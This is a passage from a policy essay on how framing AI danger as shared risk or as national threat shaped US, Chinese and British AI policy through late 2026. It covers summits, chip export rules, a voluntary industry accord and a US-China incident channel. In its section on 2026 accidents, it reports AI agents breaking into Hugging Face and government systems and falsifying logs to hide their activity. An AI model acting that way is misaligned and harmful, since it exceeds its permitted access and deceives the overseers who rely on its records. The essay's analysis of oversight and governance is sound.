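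AI is easier to control than emissions, at least for now, because fewer actors are involved. But a limit on training runs would in some respects be harder to enforce than a rule on uranium. Governments controlled and funded early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead AI development, sell the technology widely, and may continue regardless of what governments do. The bomb had no market in 1946, and the economic value of atomic power was still uncertain. AI already has customers, investors and users who would lose something if governments restricted it.

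This could make lock-in happen sooner. Rendall expects the pattern he found in nuclear history to apply to climate engineering and possibly to AI. His climate example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying might reduce warming for years and encourage governments to keep emitting greenhouse gases. If a war or pandemic then stopped it, temperatures could rise very quickly.

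Rendall doubts that the danger from AI would pass once someone learned how to align a superintelligent system with human aims, though many researchers think it would. Alignment may be a long and untidy process, and a solution may stop working as systems change. If so, AI would resemble nuclear weapons, with some danger every year for as long as the systems exist. Companies and governments would then have the same temptation to accept one more year of risk in return for immediate benefits.

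AI differs from climate change most in its military value. A country that delays AI may fear that a rival will use its lead to defeat it. Cutting emissions may lose a country some income, but it doesn't usually raise that fear. Climate politics, which has been peaceful but has achieved only modest results, is therefore a doubtful guide to what framing AI danger as a risk would achieve.

Nuclear weapons are the closer comparison, but their strategic value had a limit that AI's may lack. Once a state can survive an attack and still destroy its attacker, more warheads add much less to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being strategically useful. Without such a point, two states might never both feel safe enough to stop. An agreement would then need another basis, such as strong evidence that the next system could escape the control of whichever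 state built it.

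## What has happened in AI policy since 2023

Governments had no such evidence in November 2023, when Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. But the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared there that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

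By November 2026, American AI policy favored both cooperation and competition with China. At a press conference, President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, and also said that "whoever wins SI wins." SI, short for "super intelligence," is his administration's name for AI in general. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports both remarks.

### Ten episodes

In each episode below, people with power described AI in a particular way and took or proposed a measure. The last column gives a judgment of the result by early December 2026.

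| Date | Speaker | Framing | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nov. 2023** | Governments at Bletchley Park | Risk to everyone | Joint declaration; British institute to test models | Mild restraint |
| **Feb. 2025** | Vice President Vance in Paris | National advantage, with authoritarian states as the threat | Opposition to strict AI rules | Acceleration |
| **Feb. 2025** | British government | Criminal and security threats from misuse | AI Safety Institute renamed AI Security Institute | No clear change |
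| **May 2025** | Supporters of a bill in the US House | Race with China | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation | None, because Congress dropped it |
| **Aug. 2026** | OpenAI | Failure of its own safeguards | Public report; two-week pause in some training | Brief restraint and some openness |
| **Sept. 2026** | Dario Amodei | Danger from moving too fast | Outside evaluators and a coordinated pace | Restraint, mostly still proposed |
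| **Sept. 2026** | Trump and Xi | Shared risks alongside rivalry | AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Communication, but no limit on development |
| **Sept. 2026** | Trump and AI companies | Self-regulation | Voluntary accord on controls and audits | Mild restraint if companies comply |
| **Oct. 2026** | Trump | American leadership | Super Intelligence Force | Acceleration as its aim |
| **Nov. 2026** | US Commerce Department | Chinese access to American chips | New export licenses | Restraint of a rival |

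These episodes suggest that framing and results are only loosely connected. Vance and Trump spoke of national advantage and wanted to move faster, but the ban on state regulation failed even though its supporters used similar language. The British government adopted the language of security but did not start a race.

None of the episodes clearly led to secrecy, although a successful secret program would not appear in the table. The best reason to expect more secrecy is that Trump put the head of the American intelligence agencies in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Morsut and Rhinard's indicators include who is in charge as well as the language used. By these indicators, the force is closer to threat framing than the US-China dialogue, which economic officials lead.

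### How the race with China became an argument against rules

The American turn against AI safety rules in 2025 is the episode that best fits the claim that framing AI danger as a national threat speeds up a race. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office and issued an order promoting American leadership in AI three days later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* develops the argument from these events.

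At the Paris summit that February, Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." He also said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities. The United States declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

AI companies made similar arguments to the government in March. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," and Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

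Abiri argues that officials who equate security with a lead in AI come to see rules as a danger. If a required test delayed a new model by two months, they would count the delay as a loss to national security, and could say the same about the next test.

The timing partly supports this explanation. Trump's new order, Vance's speech and the companies' requests all came within two months of each other, and all treated regulation as an obstacle to American leadership. Policy changed as well as rhetoric, since the federal government lost the power that Biden's order had given it to require reports on large training runs.

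However, the Republican Party had already promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Rivalry with China was therefore only one reason for the repeal, and Vance's speech and the companies' requests came too late to have caused it.

The defeat of the ban on state regulation is stronger evidence against a simple causal story. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Senators had heard the warning about China, but many also worried about children's safety online or wanted states to keep their powers. In the Copenhagen School's terms, supporters of the ban made a securitizing move and their audience rejected it.

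### Accidents and voluntary limits in 2026

The next large change came after accidents at an American company. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

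These incidents fit Corry's idea of risk well, because the conditions for harm lay in how a developer built, tested and supervised its agents. A government looking only for enemies could miss such a danger.

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach in August. Axios reported that the company had also paused some training for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI made both decisions itself, and neither required its competitors to pause.

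On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first of these. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's very different view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", from a *New York Times* report published two days later.

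Trump nevertheless signed an agreement with AI companies at the end of the month. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their AI systems can do, set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee those teams. Trump called the agreement morally binding and emphasized self-regulation.

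The teams and auditors are due by the end of 2026, and the White House says the companies want the committee to meet by January 31, 2027. Those dates provide a basic check on whether the companies have kept their word. But the accord has no legal force, so a company could meet every deadline and still train a model that its own auditors thought was dangerous.

In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work to keep America ahead in AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. In early December, government officials met with AI companies to discuss the next steps under the accord, so the effort to keep America ahead and the work on safety promises are now closely connected.

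That connection could help if intelligence officials find dangers that companies miss or hide. It could also leave safety reviewers working for people whose main task is to stay ahead of China. If the independent committee found a serious problem, those officials might prefer to keep it secret.

### Why two rivals agreed to talk

The US-China dialogue fits the claim about national threat framing much less well. The Trump administration described AI as a race with China throughout the second half of 2026 but also agreed to discuss some of AI's dangers with China.

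Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that Bessent named uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks they discussed. Both governments could fear these dangers without having to trust each other.

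The agreement came during Xi's visit to Washington later that month. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. They agreed to these despite their disagreement over the name, with the American statement using "SI" and the Chinese one "AI." China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

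An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents enter a Chinese power company's network during a test. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States, but might not know whether a person, a faulty system or the American government was responsible. If the power then failed, Chinese leaders could mistake an accident for an attack. A quick and believable explanation from Washington through the channel might stop them from retaliating.

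Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, says that each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents before the channel could work. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to handle the reports. If reporting were voluntary in the United States, a company that didn't report an incident would also keep the American government from warning Beijing.

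The US and Chinese governments have not publicly settled the most basic details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, a cyberattack using AI or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer on each side. The definition matters because the two governments would be rivals in a dispute over theft but would share the problem of an agent that escapes control.

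Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI launch major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

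The Chinese account was more cautious. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it didn't mention limits on military systems. The article also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent described a broader promise, but he didn't define what counts as a major military action or explain how much human involvement would be enough.

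A commander could approve an entire operation in the morning and leave AI to choose every target that afternoon. That would count as human involvement under one reading of the agreement, but a stricter reading would require someone to approve each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

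Bessent told CNBC that the talks and the race were "two very different" subjects, and said of American progress in AI, "We must stay ahead." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to approve the talks. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is well ahead has more room to be careful. If Chan is right, news of a Chinese breakthrough could make the next round of talks harder.

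The talks show that national threat framing doesn't rule out cooperation. They are weaker evidence that it allows restraint, because neither government has promised to delay or limit a training run. That same week, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist regulation," and told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value." Five days after the Washington summit ended, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

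In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposes that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said earlier in November that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Even with a shared test, each government would still have to decide what to do when a model failed it.

UDN reports that the governments chose November 27 for the next exchange. Its report and Abiri's article predate that date, so neither can show whether the exchange took place or achieved anything.

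### How Chinese officials describe AI

China's government has also used national security to promote AI. In its 2017 development plan, it called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China a world leader by 2030. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government used security language to mobilize local governments, companies, scholars and the public. He linked this to fear of falling behind in technology and to the Communist Party's concern for its own rule. He also thought too much emphasis on security could undermine China's aims in AI.

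This was a form of national securitization, but the danger was that China would lack advanced AI, more than that an AI system would escape control. That framing encourages faster development even if nobody mentions superintelligence. In Zeng's account, the state began the securitization to influence companies and local officials, whereas in the American debate companies often used security arguments to influence the state.

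Chinese officials now speak to foreign audiences more about shared risk. China signed the Bletchley declaration and the Paris statement. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi told the other leaders at the summit that their economies were like passengers in the same boat.

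The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published a week before the meeting, called for putting cooperation first, limiting competition and controlling disagreements. It also accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China, and warned against turning technology into a political contest between blocs.

This language may be sincere, but it also suits a country that wants access to restricted chips, because export controls look like a failure to cooperate if AI is a shared problem. The same controls look reasonable if AI is a weapon that one rival must keep from another, so an American official would have an equally clear interest in describing it that way.

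China has talked about the risks of AI and has also regulated it. Since 2023, it has required security assessments for many public AI services. But the rules cover political content as well as safety, so outsiders can learn little from a company's compliance about how well it prevents a loss of control of AI. China is also building its own chip industry. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that American licenses allow, because China was trying to develop its own.

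Chinese policy therefore offers little support for the idea that risk framing by itself slows development. A government can regulate AI services, talk about shared dangers and still build AI as fast as its resources permit. Building at that pace doesn't prove that China is racing to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it has begun to.

### Whether rivalry explains the policies

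Competition between states could explain both the language and the policies, as defenders of the emergency framing argue. The order of events supports this explanation for chip export controls. The United States introduced broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and a year before the Bletchley summit. American officials wanted to limit China's military use of advanced computing. Warnings about superintelligence didn't start that policy, though they may have strengthened it.

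Yet the rivalry between the United States and China changed much less than US chip policy did. In 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again within months, and later agreed to license the more powerful H200. On November 16, 2026, it announced another restriction. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep Chinese companies from using them through data centers there. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

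The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. When reporters asked Trump earlier that week about disagreements within his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said nobody would want to insult China just before arriving there. American news organizations also reported that he had put off tougher limits.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a split in Trump's cabinet over selling American chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored the sales, while Bessent took a harder position. Trump said after the meeting that he wanted to sell China only older chips, and would accept selling none. He also said that China would make its own if the United States refused.

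Neither rivalry nor framing alone seems to explain these changes. The same two countries were competing throughout, and Trump described AI as a race both when he relaxed controls and when he tightened them. Arguments within the cabinet and the timing of summits seem to explain more of the month-to-month changes.

Bessent wanted faster limits on some chip exports, yet he also led the talks on AI incidents, so he is hard to classify as a supporter of either threat framing or risk framing. He treated China's access to chips as one problem and uncontrolled agents as another, which fits Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' view that the kind of danger matters.

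In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and placed more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute still studied dangerous capabilities after this apparent move from risk to threat framing, and Britain didn't start a crash program to overtake another country.

Two differences from the United States may explain this. The British announcement was about people misusing AI, so it gave officials no rival to beat by building a model first. Britain also has less computing power and fewer leading developers, which makes a race to superintelligence less practical. The comparison can't show how much each difference matters, but it does show that having "security" in an institution's name is a poor predictor of whether a government will race.

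### What companies wanted

Companies may encourage race language because it supports policies they already want. Abiri thinks the belief that countries must sacrifice regulation survives partly because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. Rendall and colleagues cite *When the chips are down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) for evidence that a race narrative has taken hold. Its subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers" in the US-China "AI Race."

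There is good evidence that companies use the narrative. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." Those actions would also help Meta against its foreign competitors. But using an argument doesn't show that it persuaded anyone, particularly when the government already agreed.

The American turn against AI rules can't show whether company interests or national threat framing mattered more, because both favored fewer rules. Chip policy is more useful evidence because the two conflicted. Chip companies earn money from Chinese customers, while officials who fear China want to keep the best chips from them. KJZZ reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, supported sales to China. Licensing the H200 gave each side part of what it wanted, which suggests that commercial interests can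 limit the measures that threat framing would otherwise justify.

The November rule partly supports the same conclusion, because its exemption for American-headquartered companies protects cloud businesses that own data centers in the five countries. But the rule still costs chipmakers some foreign sales, so chipmakers' interests didn't control the outcome. Trump also announced penalties for companies that try to build data centers outside the United States. Companies choosing sites for cheap power or nearby customers would have little reason to ask for those penalties.

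The term "company interests" can also obscure disagreement between and within companies. Amodei has asked for laws that would limit the pace of development. Three months after Meta's chief executive called for acceleration, the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned on November 22 that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. A company can also want, at the same time, weaker export rules, common safety rules and a head start over its competitors.

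This makes the company explanation plausible but hard to test. Almost any policy will benefit some company. A stronger test would record each company's requests before a decision, then check whether officials granted them when they conflicted with the officials' own description of the threat. It would also have to count the requests that officials refused.

### How much the accidents changed

Incidents are a third possible cause, and the order of events in 2026 fits this well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI published its report and paused some training in August, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. People with that concern could point to the hacks as recent examples.

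But American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024, and Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that November, so the governments didn't need accidents to start talking. The incidents explain the channel's purpose better than they explain the decision to hold talks, because after agents had entered other people's systems, it was easier to see why governments might need to notify each other quickly.

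People also disagreed about whether the danger was a reason to slow AI development. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's essay by calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from foreign models, mainly Chinese ones, and that the best defense was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier."

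The year's best-known incidents involved agents from OpenAI, an American company, which contradicts his claim about where attacks come from. If the danger includes American agents that escape their developers' control, faster American development could make it worse, though better American AI may also help defend against any Chinese models that are dangerous.

Bessent's interview is therefore some of the best evidence that framing matters. His framing affected which incidents he mentioned and what he proposed to do about them, though it didn't cause the incidents and probably didn't cause the rivalry. Someone who began with the Hugging Face breach would more naturally ask whether American developers should test their agents more carefully.

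Experts disagree about how far this learning can go. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that fatal AI mistakes will recur until a catastrophic error makes everyone reconsider. He wants governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or prolong a war. In an earlier VOA report, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Both views can be right if an accident can persuade the two governments to exchange information but not to give up their chance of leading.

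### What games and experiments could add

We can't observe what Trump would have done if his advisers had described AI differently. Simulation games offer a limited substitute because people can face a similar problem many times. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played over four years, in which participants explore possible AI futures.

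The facilitators found that races made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe. Players reached agreements but had trouble making them robust. Unexpected crises could sharply change the course of events. The games broadly resemble 2026, when rivals agreed on a communication channel after a series of accidents but accepted no limits on development.

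The resemblance is modest evidence. The findings come from the facilitators' experience running the games, and the game's designers chose what each action could lead to. Players also don't risk their country's safety or their own careers. Most importantly, the facilitators didn't randomly assign groups a national threat framing or a risk framing, so the games can show that a race is dangerous under certain rules but not why the players began one.

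A survey experiment could isolate the effect of how the danger is described. Researchers could tell one group that China was about to overtake the United States, a second that any developer might lose control of advanced AI, and a third both. They would then ask all three groups about required testing, a pause in training and a secret government program. The third group would be especially informative because people who hear about AI from Aschenbrenner or Amodei hear both warnings.

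Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which tested warnings about extinction, measured concern about different harms rather than support for a race. Even results from a better-designed experiment on the public might not apply to a president or a security adviser. Researchers could partly address this by running the experiment with legislative staff and former officials, and by asking them to choose between policies with the same cost. If the warning about China increased support for secrecy and speed while the facts about AI stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that framing changes what people are willing to do.
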